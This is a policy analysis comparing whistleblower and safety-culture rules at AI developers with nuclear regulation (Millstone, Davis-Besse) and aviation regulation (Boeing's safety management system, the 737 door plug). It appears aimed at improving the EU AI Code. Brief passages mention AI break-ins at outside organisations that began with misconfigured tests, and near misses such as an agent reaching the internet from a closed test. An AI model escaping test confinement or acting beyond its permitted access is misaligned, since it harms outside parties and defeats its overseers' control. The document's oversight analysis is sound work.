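Covered employees are those whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities is covered, while a sales engineer who happens to find the same evidence probably is not. The definition excludes contractors.

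The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem.

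SB 53 therefore protects fewer people than the EU Directive, but it protects some reports that the Directive probably misses. A covered researcher who thinks a lawful release is catastrophically dangerous does not have to identify a breach to be protected. American law has used similar standards for years, though employers might call this one vague. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) cites examples in laws that protect federal employees and railway workers who report dangers, and in a general Illinois law.

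Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must send the person who reported a concern monthly updates and inform officers and directors about reports every quarter. AIWI found neither duty in OpenAI's new policy. It also found no annual notice of employees' rights, which Measure 8.3 of the Code lists as a sign of a healthy risk culture, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but its staff cannot tell from the policy. OpenAI appears to go beyond the law by letting all staff, not only covered employees, use the anonymous hotline for these concerns.

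There is no federal equivalent yet. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but AIWI reported in January 2026 that Congress had not enacted it. The bill would help most outside California, because in other states an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

### Speaking out in 2026

Staff went public again in 2026. In July, employees of AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so leaving cost him money, as it does at most start-ups. OpenAI's old threat was different because it could cost people money they had already earned if they spoke. According to KSAT, people from AI companies and recently departed employees testified about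 AI risk to the New York City Council on 5 October.

SB 53 would not protect a California evaluator for giving confidential information to that council, because a city council in New York is neither California's attorney general nor a federal authority. OpenAI's policy might, since its list of outside authorities includes some local bodies. Secrecy agreements pose less risk to someone who gives only general opinions about AI, but an employer can still hold those opinions against them.

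These events are poor evidence on whether internal channels work. A letter or a resignation does not show whether the person used the hotline first, and successful internal reports usually stay private. Many public warnings also concern how fast the whole industry is moving, which no hotline can settle, and a review like OpenAI's would probably conclude that the right leaders had already considered it. Better evidence would be a case where someone reported a specific problem internally, such as a skipped evaluation, and the company ignored it.

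Some staff seem to distrust the reporting channels. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" after an official report, and another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. AIWI published only selected quotes, so readers cannot tell how common these views are.

AIWI also cites SEC figures. In 2021, about 75% of whistleblower award recipients had first raised the problem inside their company, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. These figures suggest that internal reporting is risky, but they describe different groups of people. An employer also cannot retaliate against someone for reporting without knowing that they reported, so people who report only to the SEC, often in secret, will appear less often among the victims. AIWI's advice to see an independent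 lawyer before reporting anything serious is sensible either way.

Companies could settle much of this by publishing figures on reports and on what happened to the people who made them. AIWI says no major AI developer does so, although just over half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published some statistics on whistleblowing cases.

### Secrecy and security

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, which includes such protections. Security is a more serious concern than trade secrets. A report about a dangerous biology test may contain details that would help someone make a weapon, and an employee who copies files as proof may leave them where hackers can reach them.

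These are good reasons to limit what people publish, but much weaker ones to limit what they tell a regulator. SB 53 covers only reports made to authorities or within the company, and the 2024 signatories accepted limits to protect trade secrets. A careful employee can also usually leave out the dangerous details. To show that Tarnholm cancelled a biology test, its evaluator needs the test plan and the release date, not the results. Whistleblower policies contain no trade secrets, as AIWI points out, so neither secrecy nor security explains why a company would keep its policy private.

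The argument is stronger when an authority cannot store sensitive files safely, and a company can fairly insist on a secure way to hand them over. But secrecy inside the company also makes concerns harder to raise. An engineer at Anthropic who now gets only the redacted Risk Report may notice that a conclusion looks wrong but have no evidence to report.

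## Safety culture rules in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators faced the problem of staff keeping quiet about danger decades before AI developers did. They call the habits they want "safety culture", the nuclear counterpart of risk culture, and it means above all putting safety before output. Much of what they publish about it is advice, and their enforceable rules are narrower. The advice failed at two American plants.

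### From Chernobyl to an international standard

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, reviewed the accident and introduced the term "safety culture" in its report that year. People soon used the term widely without agreeing on what it meant or how to tell whether a plant had a safety culture.

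IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), by the same group, defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The group expected every operator to say it already worked this way, so it also described visible signs of a good safety culture. Large operators have an internal unit that monitors nuclear safety and reports to senior management. Bonuses do not depend on output alone. Managers treat mistakes as a source of experience and discipline people for gross negligence, but never in a way that encourages them to hide errors, an idea that aviation later developed into just culture.

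The group also suggested questions for staff, such as whether they follow procedures when a quicker method is available. It meant the questions to aid self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist.

The agency later turned the idea into requirements. GSR Part 2 (2016), the part of the IAEA's *General Safety Requirements* on leadership and management for safety, makes senior managers responsible for fostering a strong safety culture and having it assessed regularly. But the IAEA's requirements bind a country's operators only if that country adopts them.

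### Law and policy

The EU put safety culture into law with Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014), which amended the nuclear safety directive of 2009. Under Article 8b, national law must require both the regulator and the licence holder to take measures that "promote and enhance an effective nuclear safety culture". These must include:

- management systems that give due priority to safety and encourage staff at every level to question practices and report problems promptly;
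- records and evaluations of operating experience;
- reports to the regulator of events that could affect safety;
- education and training.

A nuclear operator needs all four, whereas the indicators in Measure 8.3 of the Code are optional. The directive also requires regulators to have enforcement powers, up to revoking an operator's licence where appropriate. Member states had until August 2017 to write these rules into national law.

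The United States chose to address safety culture through policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) sets out what the US regulator expects of everyone who works with nuclear materials, including suppliers of safety equipment. It lists nine traits of a positive safety culture, among them leaders who show commitment to safety in their decisions, prompt correction of problems, and an environment in which people raise concerns without fear. The ninth trait, a "questioning attitude", is on the list because NRC staff wanted to address complacency.

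The statement is neither binding nor enforceable, and the NRC did not write the traits for use in inspections. When several people asked during the consultation how the NRC would enforce the statement, the agency answered that it could have made a rule but thought a policy statement would engage the industry more effectively. The NRC's ban on retaliation does have the force of law.

| Rule | Status | What it asks | What the authority can do |
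|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA requirements | Standard that countries may adopt | Foster a strong safety culture and assess it regularly | Advise and review |
| Euratom directive | EU law, applied through national law | Four compulsory kinds of measure | Depends on the country, up to revoking a licence |
| NRC policy statement | Policy | Nine traits | Nothing, unless the operator also breaks a rule |
| US ban on retaliation | Law | No punishment for protected reports | Fine the company, or suspend or revoke its licence |
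| Measure 8.3 of the Code | Voluntary | Promote a healthy risk culture, with optional indicators | Withhold credit for following the Code |

### The ban on retaliation

*Employee protection* (2011), section 50.7 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, forbids nuclear licence holders and their contractors to punish employees for activities such as reporting possible violations to the NRC or their employer, refusing to do something unlawful after pointing out the problem, and testifying before Congress. An employee punished for this has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages.

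The most useful difference from the Code is that the nuclear rules protect reports to the employer. The Code's indicator covers only information given to authorities. Tarnholm's chief risk officer had told only her boss that a test was incomplete. If Tarnholm ran reactors and the test was a legal requirement, the ban would protect her from dismissal for that report.

The rule also forbids any employment agreement that would discourage an employee from making such a report. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which threatened people with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company, would have been hard to reconcile with it. Employers must display a notice of these rights where workers can see it on their way to or from work. They can still dismiss a whistleblower for legitimate reasons, so many cases depend on why the employer acted.

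NRC's *10 CFR 50.7, Employee Protection* (1984) reminded reactor owners of the ban, so it dates to at least the early 1980s and was in force throughout the events at Millstone.

### Millstone

Northeast Utilities, a power company, owned Millstone, a plant with three reactors in Connecticut. When the company refuelled Unit 1, workers moved all the reactor's fuel into a storage pool at once, sometimes about 65 hours after shutdown, although the plant's rules called for waiting 250 hours. Fuel gives off a lot of heat just after shutdown, so the early transfers left the pool's cooling system with less margin if something broke.

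George Galatis, a senior engineer, raised this inside the company from 1992 and petitioned the NRC in August 1995. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month none of the three reactors was running. An NRC review group found that managers had for years been slow to fix problems and hostile to employees who reported them.

On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent third party, approved by the NRC, to oversee it. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, whose staff interviewed workers, checked how managers dealt with complaints, and looked for departments where people had stopped speaking up. A separate order required an independent check of the plant's technical repairs. The NRC's commissioners had to vote before any of the plant's reactors could restart.

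Unit 3 restarted in the summer of 1998 and Unit 2 in the spring of 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again. The NRC fined the company $2.1 million, which was small compared with the cost of replacing the plant's electricity for more than two years.

The oversight was strong because the regulator approved the overseer, the overseer could talk to staff, and the company earned nothing from the plant until the regulator was satisfied. OpenAI's arrangement with its embedded assessors lacks at least the last of these features, and the assessors have limited access to staff. The NRC's ordinary supervision of Millstone was weaker. The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had long known about the fuel practice but had not checked it against the plant's licence.

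### Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy owned Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which eats through ordinary steel if it leaks and collects on a hot surface. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar plants to check the nozzles on top of the reactor for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed on a compromise date of 16 February.

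In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found a football-sized hole in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's highly pressurized cooling water.

There had been signs for years. Rust and boric acid kept clogging filters inside the building, and staff kept changing them. After the 2000 refuelling, they left acid deposits on the reactor head because the deposits were hard to reach, and managers repeatedly postponed a modification that would have given better access. In its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed a focus on production combined with doing the minimum the rules required.

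The NRC kept the plant shut for two years. When it allowed the restart on 8 March 2004, it ordered five years of annual outside assessments of operations, engineering, the correction of problems, and safety culture. In 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history.

Production pressure affected the regulator too. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had compromised on the inspection date largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout and had rated the plant's performance as good. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC for having no way to assess safety culture. The 2011 policy statement describes an unnamed incident that led to "important changes" in reactor oversight, and the description fits Davis-Besse.

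### How inspectors examine culture

The NRC monitors what plants do and infers their safety culture from that. Since 2006, it has also identified which habit contributed to each fault its inspectors find. If a pump fails because a technician skipped a step, for example, the underlying cause might be a badly written procedure, a rushed schedule, or a supervisor who ignored an earlier warning. These causes are called "cross-cutting" because the same habit can affect pumps, radiation protection and emergency drills. If the same cause keeps appearing, the NRC can treat it as a separate issue and ask the operator to assess its safety culture.

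Inspectors also test whether a plant has a "safety conscious work environment", where staff feel free to raise concerns with managers or the NRC. They ask workers whether they would report a problem, to whom, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for doing so. They compare the answers with complaints that reach the NRC directly. If people seem afraid, the agency can write to the company that runs the plant and demand an explanation, as it did in 2016 at Watts Bar in Tennessee after finding that control room operators did not feel free to speak up. Surveys and focus groups matter more at plants with serious problems, where the NRC can ask for an independent assessment and check the results itself.

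The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes that, with others already approved, would cut routine inspection hours by 38%, from a standard of 2,012 hours a year at a two-reactor site. The staff argued that plants had become safer, citing a drop of about 60% over 25 years in events that could have led to a serious accident. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 were also about half as frequent as in the early 2000s.

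The commissioners approved the changes on 25 March. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the team that inspects how plants find and fix problems will come every three years instead of every two, with two fewer members. It will look only at the operator's system for correcting faults and will no longer interview workers about raising concerns. It is unclear whether anyone will take over those interviews.

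The NRC will also document fewer minor findings, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Operators must still correct the faults, but inspectors will have fewer records to help them spot recurring causes. The fleet-wide improvement is evidence for lighter inspection, but it is weaker evidence for looking less closely at culture, because good ratings did not reveal the trouble at Davis-Besse.

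The proposal shows one practice that AI developers could copy. An NRC employee formally objected to the change in how findings are screened, and the staff sent the objection and their response to the commissioners who voted on the proposal. The text is not public.

### Culture surveys and plant performance

Stephanie Morrow and Valerie Barnes of the NRC and Kenneth Koves of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer-review body, ran the best test of whether safety culture surveys capture anything useful. Their 2014 paper, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, uses a 2010 survey of 2,876 workers at 63 sites, 97% of the U.S. total. They compared each site's answers with measures such as unplanned shutdowns and inspection findings.

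Sites with better survey results tended to do better on several measures in the same year. The link with later performance was less consistent, and the researchers called for more work before anyone drew conclusions about cause. The correlations were modest. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is enough to be statistically significant but explains only about 6% of the differences between sites.

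Poor performance could cause poor survey results, since workers may give more negative answers when their plant has just had a bad year. The survey reached about 46 people per site, so it could have missed a department where workers were afraid. No plant in the sample had a major accident, so the study cannot show whether surveys predict one. However, decades of common training have probably made American plants alike, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

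AI developers could not repeat even this test, because with 15 companies only a correlation above about 0.5 would be statistically significant. The AI Office therefore has no statistical basis for treating good survey results as a sign of safety.

### What carries over to AI developers

Several researchers have argued that AI should borrow from nuclear safety. Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Affirmative Safety* (2024), propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to prove to a regulator that their risks are acceptable, with safety culture as part of the proof. David Manheim, in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), also favours a safety culture for AI but points out that the field has no agreement on which risks matter most and no standard safety practices.

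Safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf raised a related difficulty in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Engineers assess a system against a defined use and environment, but a general-purpose model has neither. Davis-Besse's operator knew that boric acid corrodes steel, so leaving it on the reactor head was plainly wrong, but an evaluator who sees a model behave oddly in a test often cannot tell whether the behavior matters.

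I think this objection is strong against copying nuclear procedures but weaker against copying the culture rules, because staff most need permission to ask awkward questions when no manual lists the dangers.

The regulator's power is harder to transfer to AI. Nobody needs a licence to train a model in the EU, so the AI Office cannot make a healthy culture a condition of starting work. The Euratom directive also requires a nuclear regulator to be functionally separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy, whereas the Commission, which includes the AI Office, both supervises AI developers and promotes European AI. The US is a weaker model of regulatory independence than it used to be, because the White House now reviews the NRC's rules. Critics quoted in E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* call this political interference.

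Inspecting 15 developers at the old American standard of 2,012 hours each would take about 30,000 hours a year, or roughly 18 full-time staff before preparation and travel. The AI Office could not spare that many of its 40 safety staff, but it could place one or two resident inspectors at the few largest companies. They would need to understand AI research well enough to know what to ask, and Davis-Besse shows that being on site does not guarantee that they will.

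Peer review would be harder still for AI companies to adopt. American nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams visit each plant about every two years, chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and insurers take the ratings into account. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one accident could ruin the industry. He found that peer pressure worked partly because operators knew the NRC could step in. Most of the operators had regional monopolies and little to lose by sharing their methods. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival's reviewer would see valuable secrets. A serious accident could make them more willing to accept peer review, as Three Mile Island did for the power companies, but the accord the AI developers signed in Washington leaves each company to hire its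 own auditor.

Oversight after a serious failure is the easiest part of the nuclear rules to copy. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, a developer could commit to an outside overseer, approved by the AI Office, who would speak confidentially with staff and report each year on whether staff feel free to raise concerns. A lawyer might argue that this commitment goes beyond reducing a risk. The developer would have to volunteer it, but might prefer it to a restriction on its model.

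## Safety management and just culture in aviation

Nuclear regulators mostly judge safety culture from outside, by examining faults and talking to workers. Aviation regulators also prescribe much of what should produce a good culture: a safety management system, a manager who controls the budget and is accountable for safety, and protection for people who report their own mistakes. Boeing had a safety management system that the US regulator had accepted, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of one of its new aircraft in flight.

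### The safety management system

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets standards that countries write into their own law. It expects airlines and manufacturers, among others, to run a safety management system, a routine for finding hazards and dealing with them before they cause an accident. The system has four parts:

- safety policy, which covers the company's goals and who is responsible for what;
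- safety risk management, which means finding hazards, judging how serious they are and choosing controls;
- safety assurance, which means checking whether the controls work;
- safety promotion, which means training and communication.

Suppose an airline wants to fly to an airport surrounded by mountains. Its planners identify sudden winds as a hazard and require each pilot to complete a simulator session before their first landing there. Over the following months, they check landing data to see whether the sessions help, and they tell crews what they find.

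The EU uses the broader term "management system". Its rules for airlines require clear lines of responsibility, a safety policy, trained staff, and a process for identifying hazards, reducing the risks and verifying that the measures work. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system* reproduces them. Since 2023 the EU has phased in similar requirements for companies that design and build aircraft.

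### The accountable manager

Every EU airline must appoint an accountable manager, usually the chief executive. This person has "the authority for ensuring that all activities can be financed" and carried out according to the rules, in the wording of the UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*. The manager also has "direct safety accountability". Under guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the manager signs a statement that the airline will always comply with the requirements.

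| Question | Accountable manager at an EU airline | Risk owner under Measure 8.1 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| How many people? | One | Usually several, such as the heads of research and product |
| Who controls the money? | The accountable manager | Not specified; the management bodies oversee resources under Measure 8.2 |
| Is there a signed commitment? | Yes | No |
| Does the regulator have a say in who it is? | Yes, it approves a change in advance | No |

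The second row matters most. Suppose Tarnholm's head of research wants to repeat a biology test that gave an ambiguous result, but the finance director will not pay for the chips. Under the Code, the head of research owns the risk and can fairly blame the finance director, who owns none of it. In an airline, the accountable manager answers for safety and can also approve the spending, so they cannot blame someone else for withholding the money.

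Making the chief executive the accountable manager creates a conflict of interest, because the chief executive has the most to gain from an early launch. Aviation regulators accept this conflict because others, including the company's safety staff and the regulator, watch the accountable manager. The airline must also nominate managers for areas such as flight operations and maintenance, who answer to the accountable manager. An AI developer could likewise keep its heads of research and product as risk owners and add an accountable manager above them. The Code permits this because its four responsibilities are a minimum.

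### The safety manager

A safety manager runs the safety management system day to day, but the people who run the flights remain responsible for safety. Sassofia (2022), a training firm, argues that making safety managers responsible for delivering safety without giving them control of budgets and procedures is "doomed to fail". The Code assigns risk ownership to the heads of research and product for the same reason. Under EASA's guidance, the accountable manager of a larger operator should also chair a safety review board attended by the heads of the operating departments.

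According to EASA's *FAQ n.19140* (2014), the binding rule for airlines does not require a safety manager. Appointing one is a recognised way to meet the rule, much as appointing a separate monitor is one way to earn the Code's presumption. An airline can replace its safety manager without approval but must notify the authority. The EU's rules for aircraft maintenance companies are stricter and give the people in charge of safety management direct access to the accountable manager, a right the Code does not give its monitor.

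### Reporting mistakes without punishment

A safety management system needs information that often only one person has. A mechanic who realises at home that he may have left a tool inside an engine is the only one who can prevent a possible accident, and he will hesitate to report it if doing so could get him fired.

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and people who design or build aircraft to report certain events within 72 hours of learning of them. A separate regulation lists those events. Staff can also report anything else they consider a hazard through a voluntary system. The company must pass important reports to the authority, analyse them and, where it finds a safety risk, send preliminary results within 30 days and normally the final results within three months.

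The regulation defines just culture as one in which people are not punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Under Article 16, employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. Member states must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. Each company must adopt internal just culture rules after consulting its staff, and each member state must designate a body to hear complaints.

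The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care evidently required in the circumstances, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A mechanic loses the protection for signing off an inspection he never did, but not for forgetting a step after an interruption. Because the protection concerns the information in the report, an employer may still act on evidence it gets in another way.

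The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report a breach of law, but it does not excuse an engineer's own mistakes at work. Suppose a Tarnholm engineer discovers that a test environment she set up the day before was connected to the internet, and she reports her mistake. She may have broken no law, and neither the Directive nor the Code's indicator on retaliation protects her from dismissal for the mistake. Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations began with misconfigured tests, so reports like hers could be very valuable.

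### What reporting systems gain

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which had recently promised not to punish pilots who reported such incidents. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then arranged for the space agency NASA to collect confidential reports from the whole industry, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could fine them.

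After a 2001 Danish law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own errors, the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers must have been keeping most problems to themselves out of fear, because Danish airspace had not become more dangerous.

Safety reports let a company fix a confusing instruction after the first near miss, whereas punishing the person who misread it would leave the instruction just as confusing. More reports do not prove that accidents will fall, and fatal accidents are now too rare for a small country to measure any difference.

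### Boeing's system on paper

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a sensor gave false readings, and software that relied on it repeatedly pushed the nose down. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over the agency's evaluation of the aircraft. The Department agreed to defer prosecution if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and met new compliance terms, according to Hindustan Times' *As Boeing 737 Max faces FAA scrutiny over possible fuselage cracks* (2026).

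The FAA relies on qualified Boeing employees to inspect and approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf, and they must do this independently of Boeing. In 2020 a House of Representatives committee reported the results of a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing had been slow to adopt a safety management system. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected the safety benefits "to be small", and in 2015 it promised to adopt one in a settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses. After the crashes it moved faster. Its board set up a permanent safety committee, the company launched a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up, and in December 2020 the FAA accepted its voluntary safety management system.

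Congress had meanwhile ordered an independent review by a panel of experts, who spent a year reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysing seven surveys and holding over 250 interviews. The panel's report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024. The table compares Boeing's formal arrangements with the panel's findings.

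| Subject | What Boeing had | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Manuals that matched the ICAO and FAA frameworks | Many employees did not know the system's purpose or their own part in it |
| Reporting | The Speak Up portal | Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager |
| Investigations | A commitment to impartiality and no retaliation | A manager who decided people's pay could also investigate reports from the same team |
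| Training | Compulsory courses in 2021, 2022 and 2023 | Boeing counted who had finished the course and did not measure what they had learned |
| Incentives | Product safety as part of executive bonuses | It made up about 4% of the annual award for 2022 |
| Independence of the staff who act for the FAA | A new reporting structure, separate from the design engineers | Better than before, but managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings |

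An AI developer with the arrangements in the middle column could point to most of the Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture. The right-hand column describes a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. The panel asked for evidence that Boeing was committed to putting safety above all else, but found none that matched the company's own descriptions.

Because employees distrusted the portal, they took most concerns to their managers. These reports did not consistently reach the safety management system, and the panel could not verify that managers resolved them systematically. Boeing's executives therefore saw only some of the hazards and could mistake a low number of portal reports for evidence that the factory was safe. Some staff who acted for the FAA said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers behaved differently and they received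 new assignments they had not asked for.

The panel relied mostly on interviews, so it could not estimate how many employees feared retaliation. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel praised a programme that taught groups of employees the principles of the safety system, which they then shared in their own work areas. It made 53 recommendations, all of which were accepted in the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

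### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug shortly after taking off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a section of cabin wall that fills an opening where some airlines want an emergency exit. The aircraft landed safely, with eight people slightly injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate aviation, reported its findings in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025).

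The plug had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. In September 2023 somebody opened it so that mechanics could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required a written record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody wrote one. The door team's most experienced member, apparently the only one who regularly opened such plugs, was on leave. Somebody closed the plug on an evening when no door team member was on duty. A photograph that Boeing staff sent each other that evening shows bolts missing in three places.

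The NTSB never found out who opened the plug or who closed it. Everyone it asked said they did not know. The investigators observed that a climate of fear would not encourage anyone who did know to come forward. One door team leader felt the company was treating him punitively as it searched for the people involved. A just culture would give the person who forgot the bolts a reason to speak, though it would not guarantee an answer.

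Fear is only part of the explanation, because Boeing also acted too slowly on the reports it received. It had known for at least ten years that staff had trouble following the removal procedure, and experienced workers had used Speak Up to warn that new colleagues needed more training. Boeing was already studying both problems when it built the aircraft. In its probable cause finding, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and it listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor.

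The NTSB also asked 15 people connected with 737 production, from quality inspectors to front-line managers, about Boeing's safety management system. None could explain what it was, although the FAA had accepted it almost three years before Boeing built the aircraft. The FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had no training in overseeing such systems, and none had audited Boeing's.

Most of the production staff said they were comfortable raising concerns with their managers, and nobody reported pressure to do work beyond their abilities. The NTSB thought the sample was too small to judge Boeing's safety culture. It planned a wider survey for October 2024 but abandoned it because of a long strike. It asked the FAA to appoint an independent panel to assess that culture.

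### Boeing in 2026

In January 2026 Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). The FAA found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at two factories. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a staff member who acts for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX on schedule, after that person had concluded that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Boeing had already reorganised the unit that these staff work in to protect its independence. The fine was the legal maximum, but Senator Richard Blumenthal said Boeing could easily absorb it as a cost of doing business.

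The FAA's other powers cost Boeing much more. After the door plug accident, it capped 737 production at 38 aircraft a month and raised the cap only in October 2025. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). The US Department of Transportation's inspector general has since opened an audit of how well the FAA supervises manufacturers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

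Boeing's safety management system was voluntary throughout these events, apart from what the 2015 settlement required. A 2024 US rule makes such systems compulsory for manufacturers, and Boeing has until May 2027 to comply. The rule will bring regular FAA oversight, which the voluntary system lacked, but it cannot ensure that staff trust the reporting channels.

### What an AI regulator could copy

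The easiest part of aviation safety management to copy is the named manager with authority over the budget. The next version of the Code could ask each Signatory to name one executive who controls both money and computing power, and who signs a statement that the people responsible for systemic risk have enough of both. When OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of chips, several managers took part in refusing its requests, and nobody had to certify that the team's share was sufficient. Signing the statement would take almost no effort, and the AI Office would know whom to ask when a company skips a promised test for lack of compute.

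Protected incident reports would take more work. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the company to report serious incidents, which broadly means events that have led to serious harm, but most aviation reports concern events that harmed nobody. An AI version would need a list of reportable near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or a safety filter being switched off by accident. Protecting staff across the EU would require legislation, but any developer can adopt a just culture rule for its own staff now. With only 5 to 15 companies in the scheme, the AI Office would also have to share anonymised lessons, because each company would see too few events to notice a pattern.

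The exception for gross negligence would be harder to apply to AI. A court can compare a pilot's conduct with a checklist, a training syllabus and what other licensed pilots do. Engineers who test AI models have no licence and few agreed procedures, so it is often unclear which risks were "obvious". An employer could exploit that by calling an embarrassing mistake gross negligence. A company could reduce the problem by defining the term in advance in writing and letting someone outside the engineer's management chain decide doubtful cases.

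Other parts of the aviation system depend on licences. An airline cannot fly without a certificate, so the regulator can insist on approving its accountable manager, and the FAA could limit Boeing's production because Boeing needs FAA approval to build aircraft. The AI Office licenses nobody, so it has no routine occasion to check whether a developer's safety system works.

Aviation also has investigators who are independent of the regulator, and EU law requires every member state to have such a body or access to one. The NTSB could therefore criticise the FAA as well as Boeing. The EU has no comparable body for AI. If the Commission examined a serious AI accident, it would also be judging its own supervision of the company. Creating an independent investigator would require new legislation and staff who understand frontier models, and the AI Office already competes with developers for such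 people.

The AI Office could copy the NTSB's simplest method without any new law. In its informal dialogues with a developer, it could ask to interview 15 randomly chosen people from different teams about who is responsible for systemic risk and what they would do if a test went wrong. The company could refuse, but its refusal would also be informative.
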